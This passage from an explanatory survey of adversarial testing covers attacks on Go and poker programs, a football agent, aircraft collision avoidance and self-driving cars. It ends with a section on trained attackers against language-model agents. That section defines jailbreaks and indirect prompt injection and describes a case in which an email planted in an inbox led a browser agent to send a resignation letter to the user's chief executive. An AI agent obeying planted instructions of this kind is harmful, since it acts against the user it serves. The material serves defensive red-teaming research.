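Another possible cause is that the networks have too few layers. Following a group around a whole ring may take more successive calculations than a 16-layer transformer can make. Tseng and colleagues tested this on smaller boards, where following a group should be easier, but the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board.

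They also built an 11-by-11 position in which Black was winning but White had a ring. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Moving one stone to break the ring lowered its estimate to 1.7%, which was correct. The board was small and the transformer could compare every part of it directly, so distance probably wasn't the problem. The number of layers might still matter, because even a small ring requires the network to keep track of which stones it has already counted. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might solve this.

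Tseng and colleagues cite ResTNet, a 2024 program that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It played better than a convolutional network of similar size and handled a set of ring positions better, but it was still vulnerable to them.

Limited search may also be part of the explanation. When the transformer used 2,048 visits on the 11-by-11 position, its estimate of White's chances fell to 6.5%, so searching far enough ahead can correct the mistake. But limited search can't explain why the transformer went wrong specifically on the ring, because it evaluated the version without a ring correctly at 512 visits. It is more plausible that the network makes the initial error and the depth of the search determines whether the program corrects it in time.

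### Networks released since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because doing so would have required merging a newer version of KataGo into their modified code. The May 2024 network is still the most recent target in their January 2025 revision.

Their results therefore don't show how vulnerable KataGo is in late 2026. The newer networks may have learned from more ring positions, and their greater size could help. But two earlier rounds of additions to KataGo's training failed to protect it from new rings, so beating the old attackers would be weak evidence that the problem is gone.

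Ke Jie's remarks in August 2026 suggest that professionals still think the weakness can be exploited, but the remarks don't measure how often a particular network loses. Shin Jin-seo's win in July 2026 came in a handicap match and isn't evidence of this weakness.

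## Estimating how exploitable poker and board-game agents are

The attacks on KataGo set lower bounds on its exploitability, but nobody knows how far below the true value those bounds are. In a small enough game, a computer can calculate the exact best response to a fixed player, so researchers can compare a trained attacker's winnings with the most any attacker could win.

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, comparing three options is enough to show that paper is the best response, with a gain of 0.25 per game. Finding the best response in poker takes far more calculation.

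### Exact answers in poker

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. If nobody folds, the better hand wins. Before each deal one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Researchers measure winnings in big blinds per hand.

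Computing a best response works backwards from the end of the game, as in an ordinary MDP. But because some cards are hidden, the attacker must choose the same action against all the hands it can't tell apart, so the calculation weights each possible hand by its probability. Researchers have computed best responses for limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed and there are about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any number of chips, has about $10^{160}$, which is far too many for this calculation.

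Some no-limit players are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a player always calls, whatever its cards, and each side has 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all the shared cards are out and bets everything if it has more than an even chance of winning. That happens on half of all hands, and it wins three-quarters of those bets, so its average gain is

$$\tfrac12\big(\tfrac34-\tfrac14\big)\times 200=50$$

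big blinds per hand.

### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) presents a method that uses little computation to find a lower bound on the exploitability of much more complicated players. Its attacker, local best response (LBR), needs no training. LBR tracks the probability of each of the opponent's 1,326 possible pairs of private cards and updates these probabilities whenever the opponent acts. For example, suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and raises with every strong hand but only a quarter of weak ones. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is $0.5/(0.5+0.125)$, or 80%.

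LBR then compares its possible actions on the assumption that after this one, nobody will bet again. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $w$ the chance of winning if the hand is played out. Folding is worth 0, and calling is worth

$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c$$

For a bet of $b$, let $f$ be the probability that the opponent folds, and $w'$ the chance of beating the hands that stay in. The bet is worth

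$$U(b)=fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+b)-(1-w')(c+b)\big]$$

Suppose the pot is 10, calling costs nothing and $w$ is 0.4, so staying in without betting is worth 4. If a bet of 10 would make the opponent fold half the time and leave LBR with a 30% chance of winning when the opponent calls, the bet is worth $5+0.5\,(6-7)=4.5$. LBR therefore bets, although it expects to lose 1 on average when the opponent calls.

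The attacker needs grey-box access because it has to know how the opponent would act with every possible hand. Since LBR plays legal poker, its average winnings can't exceed those of the true best response.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from an annual computer poker competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. The winning margin in every match among that year's top three was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. The table shows how much LBR won from each program, in big blinds per hand, depending on which bets LBR could make and when.

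| LBR's options besides folding and calling | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 2.43 |
| Two bet sizes, last two rounds | 4.04 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 2.60 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5.06 | 4.68 | 3.76 | 3.30 |

A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand, the average of the two forced bets. Each of these programs would lose more than four times as much against the opponent best able to exploit it. Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, yet LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Close results between programs were therefore a poor measure of how exploitable they were.

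The programs had all solved a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. Grouping the hands caused most of their losses, because LBR won heavily even when it used only a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet, which the simplified games almost certainly included. A fifth program didn't group hands, but its simplified game allowed only those two bet sizes, so it had to treat any other bet as one of them. LBR won 2.40 big blinds per hand from it by using 56 sizes.

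### What looking one action ahead misses

LBR doesn't account for the bets it could make later, so it undervalues waiting. Suppose that early in a hand against the player who always calls, LBR has a 60% chance of winning, and the remaining cards will settle the outcome. Betting all 200 big blinds now gains an average of $(0.6-0.4)\times200=40$ big blinds. Waiting and betting only if the cards are favorable gains an average of $0.6\times200=120$.

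In the actual test against this player, LBR won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet in every round, 49 when it had to wait for the third round, and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last. A true best response could never gain from such a restriction, because it could always choose to wait. Making LBR wait also raised its winnings against Slumbot, from 0.76 to 3.76. While it had to wait, giving it 56 bet sizes instead of two lowered its winnings from 4.02 to 3.76, which also couldn't happen to a best response.

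Betting early has another drawback against opponents who do fold, because it can drive them out before they put more money into the pot.

LBR failed most clearly against the fifth program. When LBR could use only the two bet sizes the program was built to handle, LBR lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although a full best response with the same bets would have won 0.09. A tester with only the LBR result would have learned nothing about the program's exploitability.

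### Training an attacker that can't see the cards

Timbers and colleagues replaced LBR's assumption about later play with a learned estimate. The 2022 version of their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines reinforcement learning with a tree search, much like the attack on KataGo. For poker, the search has to account for cards the attacker can't see.

Before each simulated continuation, the attacker computes the exact probability of each hand the victim could hold, using the victim's policy as in LBR, and samples a hand from those probabilities. The search then works as it did in Go, sampling the victim's moves from the victim's policy and using the attacker's own network to estimate how much the attacker will win.

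Each simulation uses a different hidden hand, but the search pools results wherever the attacker's own information is the same. This prevents it from planning one action against a strong hand and another against a weak hand when the attacker couldn't tell them apart in a real game. Drawing the hands from the correct probabilities also matters. An earlier form of the search didn't do this and could miss the best response even with unlimited computation.

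The method is practical only if the attacker can list all the hidden possibilities. That is easy with 1,326 pairs of cards, but not in Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of about $10^{33}$ ways. Limited access to the victim is a smaller problem. If the attacker sees only the victim's chosen actions, it can query the victim repeatedly or train a network to imitate it, and the result is still a valid lower bound on exploitability.

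### How close the trained attacker came

Timbers and colleagues first tested the attacker in games where they knew, or could closely estimate, how much a best response would win: Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker; Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards; and Scotland Yard, a chase across a map. They made the "partly solved" players by running an algorithm that approaches perfect play and stopping it after ten rounds, so that some weaknesses remained.

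| Victim | Game | Share of the best response's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | Leduc, limit hold'em, Goofspiel, Connect 4, small Scotland Yard maps | 90–100% |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores its cards | Leduc | 99–100% |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores its cards | Limit hold'em | 89–100% |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores its cards | No-limit hold'em | 77–100% |
| Partly solved | Goofspiel, small Scotland Yard maps | 95–100% |

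The 77% came against a player that always raises. It is probably too low, because Timbers and colleagues didn't have the exact value and divided by an upper limit of 50 big blinds per hand instead. Against players that always call, the attacker won at least 97% in all three kinds of poker.

In limit hold'em, the trained attacker did better than LBR against a random player, winning 90% of the maximum to LBR's 65%. Against a player that always calls, LBR did slightly better, winning 99% to the attacker's 97%, because its assumption that the opponent will simply call is correct.

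Another test supports measuring how much training an attack needs as well as its final result. In Leduc poker, the attacker took longer to learn to exploit a partly solved player than a player that always folds, although their exploitability was almost the same (1.01 and 1, respectively).

These checks give some support for the method, but the victims were either very simple or playing small games. A strong program in a large game is harder to exploit, and exact values aren't available there.

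### A hand-tuned rule beats the trained attacker

Results against the poker program Slumbot suggest how much a trained attacker can miss. Timbers and colleagues' attacker won 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of the 2016 version. LBR had won 4.02 per hand from the original when it couldn't bet before the third round, though at most 0.76 when it could bet in every round.

So the trained attacker found less than a third of the exploitability that LBR, a simple rule, had found once people set it to wait. The two versions of Slumbot may differ a little. The trained attacker could use only two bet sizes, but LBR reached 4.02 with the same two. The trained attacker could have waited too, but its training didn't lead it to a strategy that good, much as the learned attacks on simulated walkers sometimes did less damage than Robust SARSA.

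LBR's advantage depended on someone knowing which restriction would help. Timbers and colleagues argue that this kind of tuning is hard to carry over to other games, where there may be no known sensible rule for the rest of play. A tester who can run both methods should do so and keep the higher result, since each result is a lower bound on exploitability.

Training also takes a lot of compute. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPUv4 chips to play games and four TPUv2 chips to train the network. LBR needs no training, but evaluating an agent over 1,000 hands with 56 bet sizes could take up to eight hours.

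### AlphaZero in Go

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go agents trained with AlphaZero's method. The agents differed in how they learned to estimate their chances of winning, and both used 800 simulations per move. The attacker's search predicted the agents' replies from their networks alone, without repeating their searches.

At first, the attacker won about 20% of games against one agent and 40% against the other. The agent that lost less often to the attacker was the weaker player, winning only 23% of its games against the other agent. Timbers and colleagues concluded that a developer who compared the two only head to head might choose the more exploitable one.

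That ranking is tentative. A perfect player that alternates colours would win at least half its games, so attacker win rates of 20% and 40% don't establish that either agent is exploitable. They may instead reflect how well each attacker was trained.

The result changed when the attacker trained on a curriculum, starting against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and then facing it with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. Timbers and colleagues report win rates of around 90%, but according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, their published curve shows 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 simulations. The same paper estimates that AlphaZero with 800 simulations plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman.

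A 65% win rate against AlphaZero means its exploitability is at least 15 percentage points, out of a possible 50. The attack on KataGo established at least 47 points, but this gap doesn't show that AlphaZero was safer, because the attackers were also trained differently. Better attacker training alone raised the win rate against AlphaZero from 40% or less to 65%.

### Searching for situations instead of training an opponent

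A trained attacker usually learns one way to win, so it can miss other weaknesses. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, a method that searches directly for many different situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an attacker.

MADRID was tested on TiZero, an agent that plays simulated 11-a-side football and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. MADRID chooses where the ball and 20 players start, leaving the goalkeepers near their goals. It then compares TiZero with a reference team playing from the same position. The 51 reference teams were 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple programs supplied with the game.

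Each trial lasts at most 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match, and ends when someone scores. A goal counts as 1 for the scoring side and −1 for the other. Let $V^\theta(\pi_A,\pi_B)$ be team A's average result against team B from starting position $\theta$, with $\pi_R$ the reference team and $\pi_T$ TiZero. MADRID looks for positions with a high value of

$$V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T)-V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T)$$

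This estimates TiZero's regret, the amount it loses by not playing as well as possible. If the reference team scores against TiZero and TiZero fails to score against a copy of itself, the estimated regret is 1. A perfect team might do better than the reference team, so the true regret could be higher.

To keep the results varied, Samvelyan and colleagues divided the pitch into 160 cells and grouped positions by the cell where the ball starts. For each cell and each reference team, the search stores the position with the highest regret so far. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and ball slightly at random, and plays from the new position. If the new position has higher regret than the one stored for its cell, it replaces it. The search can therefore move from a moderately bad position for TiZero to a much worse one nearby.

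TiZero did slightly better than the reference teams on average from randomly chosen positions, as expected of a stronger team. In the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero about 90% of the time. The reference teams scored in about 70% of these short games. The search found positions that were bad for TiZero all over the pitch.

Some of TiZero's failures were basic. It passed to players who were clearly offside, which gives the other side a free kick, and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted, so they often missed easy shots that a reference team made after slowing down. Its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, and in one case three defenders let a slow-moving attacker get past and score.

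Chance may account for some of the recorded failures, because Samvelyan and colleagues averaged only four trials of each position and kept the highest results. Suppose TiZero and the reference team each score half the time when attacking from a certain position, and the defenders never score. In about one test in 256, the reference team would still score in all four trials and TiZero in none, and the search would record a regret of 1. Replaying the stored positions many more times would separate such luck from real weaknesses. The recurring mistakes the researchers saw on video are stronger evidence than any single score.

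MADRID covers every region of the pitch, but its grid records only two coordinates and a position takes 42, so each cell stands for a huge number of arrangements. It also tests TiZero only against the reference teams and copies of itself, so it would miss a weakness that appears only against an unfamiliar style of play. A trained attacker explores unfamiliar styles, but only along the lines of play its training happens to reach.

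MADRID chooses a single disturbance before play begins. It takes account of the next 128 steps but doesn't plan a series of disturbances or have to show that an opponent could bring the position about. KataGo's attacker, by contrast, had to build its trap from an empty board while KataGo was free to respond at every move. Some of MADRID's positions might never arise in a real match. A tester would still have to search for ways to steer TiZero into them to find out which ones an opponent could exploit, as Lin and colleagues' luring attack did with agents in Atari games.

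## Searching for collisions in driving and aircraft systems

In Go or poker, an attacker's wins are evidence of a flaw even when its play looks absurd, because a perfect player would not have lost to it. But in traffic some crashes are unavoidable, such as when an oncoming driver swerves across the centre line at the last moment. An attacker trained only to cause collisions would learn to do this, and it would beat a perfect driver as easily as a bad one. The worst result over many attackers is a useful score for the simulated walkers, but for every car it would be a crash.

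Testers can restrict the attacker by rewarding it for using likely disturbances, so that it finds crashes that might really happen, or by counting only crashes that the victim could have avoided. They also have to decide what they want to learn. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) treats finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

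### Rewarding likely collisions

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained an attacker for the second task. The tester supplies a simulator and a probability model of the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the manoeuvres of other vehicles. The attacker chooses a disturbance $x_t$ at every step and receives the reward

$$R(s_t,x_t)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

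Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $p$ is the probability density of the disturbance in the current state, and $d$ measures how far the episode was from a failure, for example the closest distance between two aircraft. The distance helps the attacker improve before it has found any failure. The likelihood of a sequence is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which reinforcement learning can maximise. With a large enough bonus, the attacker first looks for a failure and then for more likely ways to reach it.

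Attacks with several steps often score higher under this reward. Suppose each disturbance follows a normal distribution, so that one of $x$ standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood in the attacker's reward by $x^2/2$, and suppose a collision happens when the disturbances add up to 6. A single disturbance of 6 lowers the log-likelihood by 18. Six disturbances of 1 lower it by only 3 in total, so that sequence is $e^{15}$, or about three million, times as likely.

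### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to prevent mid-air collisions. About 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, ACAS X tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The attacker tried to cause a near-collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

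The prototype was a compiled program with a hidden memory, so the attacker couldn't read the state of the simulation. Instead, the attacker chose the seeds that start a random number generator. The same seeds reproduced the same flight, so a tree search could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. When the simulated pilots weren't following an instruction, they flew according to a model built from radar records of US air traffic, with the seeds determining its random choices. The pilots always obeyed ACAS X, but took five seconds to respond to a first instruction and three seconds for later ones.

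The attacker found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling given the same computing time found none. The 18% rate is not an estimate of risk, because Lee and colleagues started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the attacker chose what happened next. The search may also have missed near-collisions in the other 82 encounters.

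Most of the near-collisions had more than one cause. In one, two aircraft were turning toward each other, which shortened the time available, and the first had already changed its vertical speed twice. ACAS X instructed the first aircraft to climb while it was still above the other. During the pilot's five-second delay, the two crossed in altitude, so the first aircraft began its climb from below. ACAS X then reversed its instructions, but the pilots' delay left too little time, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. Turns, altitude changes and slow responses are each ordinary, but their order and timing made them dangerous here.

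The three-aircraft encounters exposed a flaw in how aircraft coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages to decide which will climb and which will descend. If one of three aircraft receives conflicting messages, it stays level and the others go around it. But in some of the attacker's encounters, all three received conflicting messages, followed identical instructions and converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on it.

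Many of the other near-collisions required such aggressive flying that Lee and colleagues considered them extremely unlikely in practice. Even the most likely failure of a very safe system can be very improbable. The simulation also left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft, so it probably made sudden manoeuvres toward another aircraft look more likely than they are.

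In another test, the attacker had to cause a near-collision with ACAS X in an encounter that the older system, TCAS, would have handled safely. It succeeded from 10 of 2,700 starting positions, and from 22 with the two systems swapped. ACAS X gives its instructions later, which avoids unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The comparison partly answers the objection that some collisions are unavoidable, because it excludes encounters that neither system could have handled safely.

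Researchers soon applied the method to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures more efficiently than tree search did, and that those failures were more likely to occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) added Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal rule about safe driving, to the reward to steer the attacker toward more relevant crashes.

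### From one failure to a crash rate

A tester who finds the most likely crash still doesn't know how often a car will crash. Suppose one kind of crash has a probability of one in a million per trip, and a thousand other kinds each have a probability of one in two million. The first kind is the most likely, but the others together are 500 times as common. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches for failures tend to converge on just one.

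Measuring an autonomous car's crash rate directly in ordinary traffic takes too long. Human drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles, and showing that an autonomous car is as safe as that would take hundreds of millions of miles. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, shortened the test by training the surrounding traffic to create danger at well-chosen moments.

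Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because almost nothing that happens on a road affects whether a crash occurs. Feng and colleagues call a state critical if at least one available manoeuvre would change the expected outcome. In practice, they identify these states by estimating the chance of a crash within about a second. Dense reinforcement learning discards all other states and links each critical state directly to the next. Feng and colleagues proved that this reduces the random noise in each training update without changing the update's average direction.

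The researchers first trained an attacker only to cause crashes. It controlled the eight vehicles nearest the victim, each with 33 possible manoeuvres every tenth of a second, or about 1.4 trillion combinations per step. Ordinary training made no progress. The dense version of training discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the attacker learned to cause crashes, including some that needed several vehicles. In one, a car cut in front of the victim and forced it to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a car behind changed lanes and caused the crash. The 28 steps between the two manoeuvres were not critical, so training linked the manoeuvres directly, and the reward for the crash passed back through far fewer steps to reach the first one.

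### Weighting the crashes

Traffic trained to be dangerous causes far too many crashes, so the tester has to correct for this when estimating the natural crash rate. Let $P(u\mid s)$ be the probability that the surrounding vehicles make manoeuvres $u$ in natural traffic, and $q(u\mid s)$ the probability in the test. Each run receives the weight

$$W=\prod_t\frac{P(u_t\mid s_t)}{q(u_t\mid s_t)}$$

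and the estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the number of all runs. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose that on a stretch of road another driver cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 trips, and that the tested car crashes in half of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 0.00005 per trip, and 1,000 ordinary trips would have a 95% chance of producing no crash. In the test, the other driver cuts in on one trip in ten.

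| | Natural traffic | Test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Expected cut-ins in 1,000 trips | 0.1 | 100 |
| Expected crashes in 1,000 trips | 0.05 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.001 |
| Estimated crash rate | 0.00005 | 50 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00005 |

If a crash requires two dangerous manoeuvres, their weights multiply. Suppose a second driver must also change lanes, with a probability of 0.01 in natural traffic and 0.5 in the test, which gives that manoeuvre a weight of 0.02. If the first manoeuvre has a weight of 0.001, the crash counts as $0.001\times0.02=0.00002$ of a natural one. In Feng and colleagues' highway simulation, the crash rate was 0.00321 per run in the test traffic and 0.000000158 in natural traffic, so the average test crash counted as about one twenty-thousandth of a natural crash.

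Changing every vehicle's behaviour at every step would make the weights vary so much that a few runs would dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, had found that a few adversarial changes to otherwise natural traffic are enough. The 2023 method therefore alters only one vehicle at a time, the one that poses the greatest danger, and the network sets only the probability of that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvre.

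The estimated crash rate can still be too low if the test traffic hardly ever produces some kind of crash that happens naturally, because most tests will miss it. Whether the network controlling the traffic learns to avoid this problem depends on where its training runs come from. Its reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a run with one, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. When the runs come from a fixed policy, the network can reduce the penalty only by making those crashes more probable in its own traffic, which lowers their weights. When the network generates its own runs, it can also reduce the penalty by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. Feng and colleagues tried both methods, and the second underestimated the crash rate.

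### Speed-up and tests with a real car

The table shows how many runs it took to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Runs in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
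| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These figures don't include the computation for training the traffic, which used 500 processor cores. But the same traffic sped up the test of a second driving model about a thousandfold without further training, so a tester may not have to retrain it for every model.

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program. It drove on empty test tracks in Michigan while a simulator sent it the positions of virtual vehicles by radio and added those vehicles to its camera images. The steering, braking and road were real, but a collision with a virtual car did no damage.

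The much larger speed-up on the tracks came from tests that used a simplified model of how people drive. Feng and colleagues chose this model because, with the realistic one, the trained traffic would still have needed about 10,000 laps, too many for a university team. The track tests show that the procedure works with a physical car, but their crash rates apply to the simplified traffic, not to Michigan's roads.

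### Crashes a careful driver would have avoided

Several recent methods exclude unfair attacks based on whether the tested car could avoid the collision, instead of using a probability model. *FREA* (2024) and *SaFeR* (2026) calculate the situations from which the tested car could still escape and use them to constrain the attacker. *Dynasto* (2026) gives an attacker on a simulated two-lane highway 30 points for a collision that meets the paper's criteria for a valid failure and a penalty for any other collision.

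Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested each collision against the legal standard in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and compares a system with a "careful and competent" human driver. They replayed each collision with the attacking car on the same path and a model of such a driver controlling the victim's speed. They attributed the collision to the victim only if the model driver would have braked in time.

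The victim was a learned planner. The attacker started as a generative model of ordinary driving, trained on recorded city traffic, and was then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for approaching and hitting the victim. At every step, a separate classifier selected which nearby car should attack, and the attacking car changed in 12% to 16% of runs.

A careful driver would have avoided 88.7% of the resulting collisions, compared with 7.3% for the earlier method STRIVE, 44.8% for the earlier method SafeSim, and 21.1% for a simple rule that steers a car into the victim's path. The attacking car exceeded physical limits on acceleration and similar measures in only 0.04% of time steps, versus 13% to 73% for the other methods. Most of the collisions reported by earlier methods were therefore weak evidence against the planner.

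The attacker's reward formula has no term for avoidability. The share of collisions that were avoidable seems to have depended more on the range of movements the attacker could represent. That share fell to 45.2% when Xiao and colleagues replaced the attacker's mixture of eight possible movements with a single one.

The avoidable share stayed high, at 87.8% and 86.0%, when the planner was changed without retraining the attacker. It fell to 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at German roundabouts. The drop at roundabouts may partly reflect the standard used to judge avoidability, because its model driver can only brake, while a person might also steer away. With two alternative model drivers, the avoidable share in city traffic was 79.7% and 97.1%, and 73.8% of collisions were avoidable under all three.

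These percentages describe only the collisions that the attacker caused. They don't show how often the planner would crash on a real road, because an avoidable collision can still be very unlikely. The replay also keeps the attacking car on its original path, so it doesn't test whether an attacker that could respond to the braking would still have caused a crash.

Xiao and colleagues' attacker uses only one car at a time. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, trained attackers that can also work in pairs. To measure what each car contributes, they rerun the scene with that car driving normally and record how much better the victim does. They add a second attacker only when the predicted harm from the pair is greater than from the first car alone. They then use the attacks to retrain the planner, limiting how far its driving can move from the original so that it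 doesn't become too cautious in normal traffic.

### How far to trust the simulated traffic

Feng and colleagues' estimate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. If simulated drivers cut in front of others half as often as real drivers do, the weighted estimate will give the wrong crash rate. Researchers have therefore tried to match simulations to accident records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a learned model of one roundabout. The model produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality, and its mix of crash types and severities was also similar to the real one.

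In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) produce simulated crashes by making drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle. They then adjust how often each kind of error happens until the mix of crashes matches the records. *Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. Because the researchers tuned the simulation to crash records, this agreement is weaker evidence of realism than a successful prediction would be. It also can't show whether people would behave the same way around a driverless car, which may brake earlier or more sharply than they expect.

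Liu and colleagues ran two tests on a newer version of Autoware. The first looks for failures in 14 driving skills, with extra cases at the difficult end and none in which a collision is unavoidable. Autoware passed six of the 14. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of cases where someone crossed outside a crosswalk, while collisions caused it to fail only 2.6% of unprotected left turns. These percentages depend on which cases the testers chose, so they don't show how often Autoware would crash in ordinary driving.

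The second test used weighted adversarial traffic and estimated the crash rate at 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. It also showed that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that Autoware's developers then fixed. *TeraSim* (2025) had earlier estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio to the human rate halved mostly because the figure used for human drivers was different, at 1.86 crashes per million miles in 2025 and 3.00 in 2026. The 2025 test also gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it, so its estimate left out crashes caused by faulty sensing.

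Autoware is a thousand times more dangerous than a human driver in this comparison, so it would remain far more dangerous even if the simulated traffic were wrong by a factor of ten. For a car about as safe as a human driver, an error of a factor of two could change which one appears safer.

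## Trained attackers against language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text and uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. An attacker can influence it with ordinary sentences. In the driving tests, a probability model of human behaviour kept the attacker realistic, but nobody has such a model for everything a stranger might write in an email. Testers therefore limit where the attacker may write and let it choose the words.

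### Turns, tool calls and planted text

The victim is a language model whose weights stay fixed while the attacker learns. A step is one conversation turn or one tool call. The state contains everything the victim has read and written so far, and anything its tools can change, such as the contents of a mailbox. The attacker again faces an MDP, but usually a partially observable one, because developers hide their instructions and the victim's reasoning.

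Researchers study two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the developer trained the model to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an incoming email. An injection alters what the victim observes, as the attacks on Atari players and walkers did, but with no limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the change. The attacker can write anything, but only in the place they control.

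The reward also depends on the attack. For a jailbreak, a judge (usually another language model) grades how harmful and detailed the victim's reply is. For an agent with tools, a program can often check the outcome directly, such as whether money left an account. An agent could defeat every injection by doing nothing, so testers also measure how often it completes the user's task.

### The attacker for the Atlas browser agent

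OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker that writes prompt injections against the agent in the ChatGPT Atlas browser. The agent can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf.

Before committing to a text, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across the draft, and returns a record of the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again, several times over. The reasoning shows whether the agent overlooked the text or read it and rejected it, which a report of failure alone wouldn't show. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over criminals who attack the same agent.

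In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

OpenAI reports that some attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. These attacks aren't multi-step by the definition used so far, because the attacker acts only once, as with the shove that sends a robot into a ditch a minute later. But the attack's effect has to last for the whole task. If an agent had a 2% chance of returning to the user's task at each step, it would complete a 100-step harmful task only 13% of the time. Success is therefore rare at first and comes long after the attacker acts, which is one reason OpenAI gives for using reinforcement learning.

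The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It has not published the attacker's success rate against either version, so the announcement doesn't show how common such attacks are or how much the update helped.

OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido. Eriksen argues that automated attackers can catch obvious failures, but that the underlying problem will remain until agents have much clearer limits on what they may do and whose instructions they follow.

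### GPT-Red

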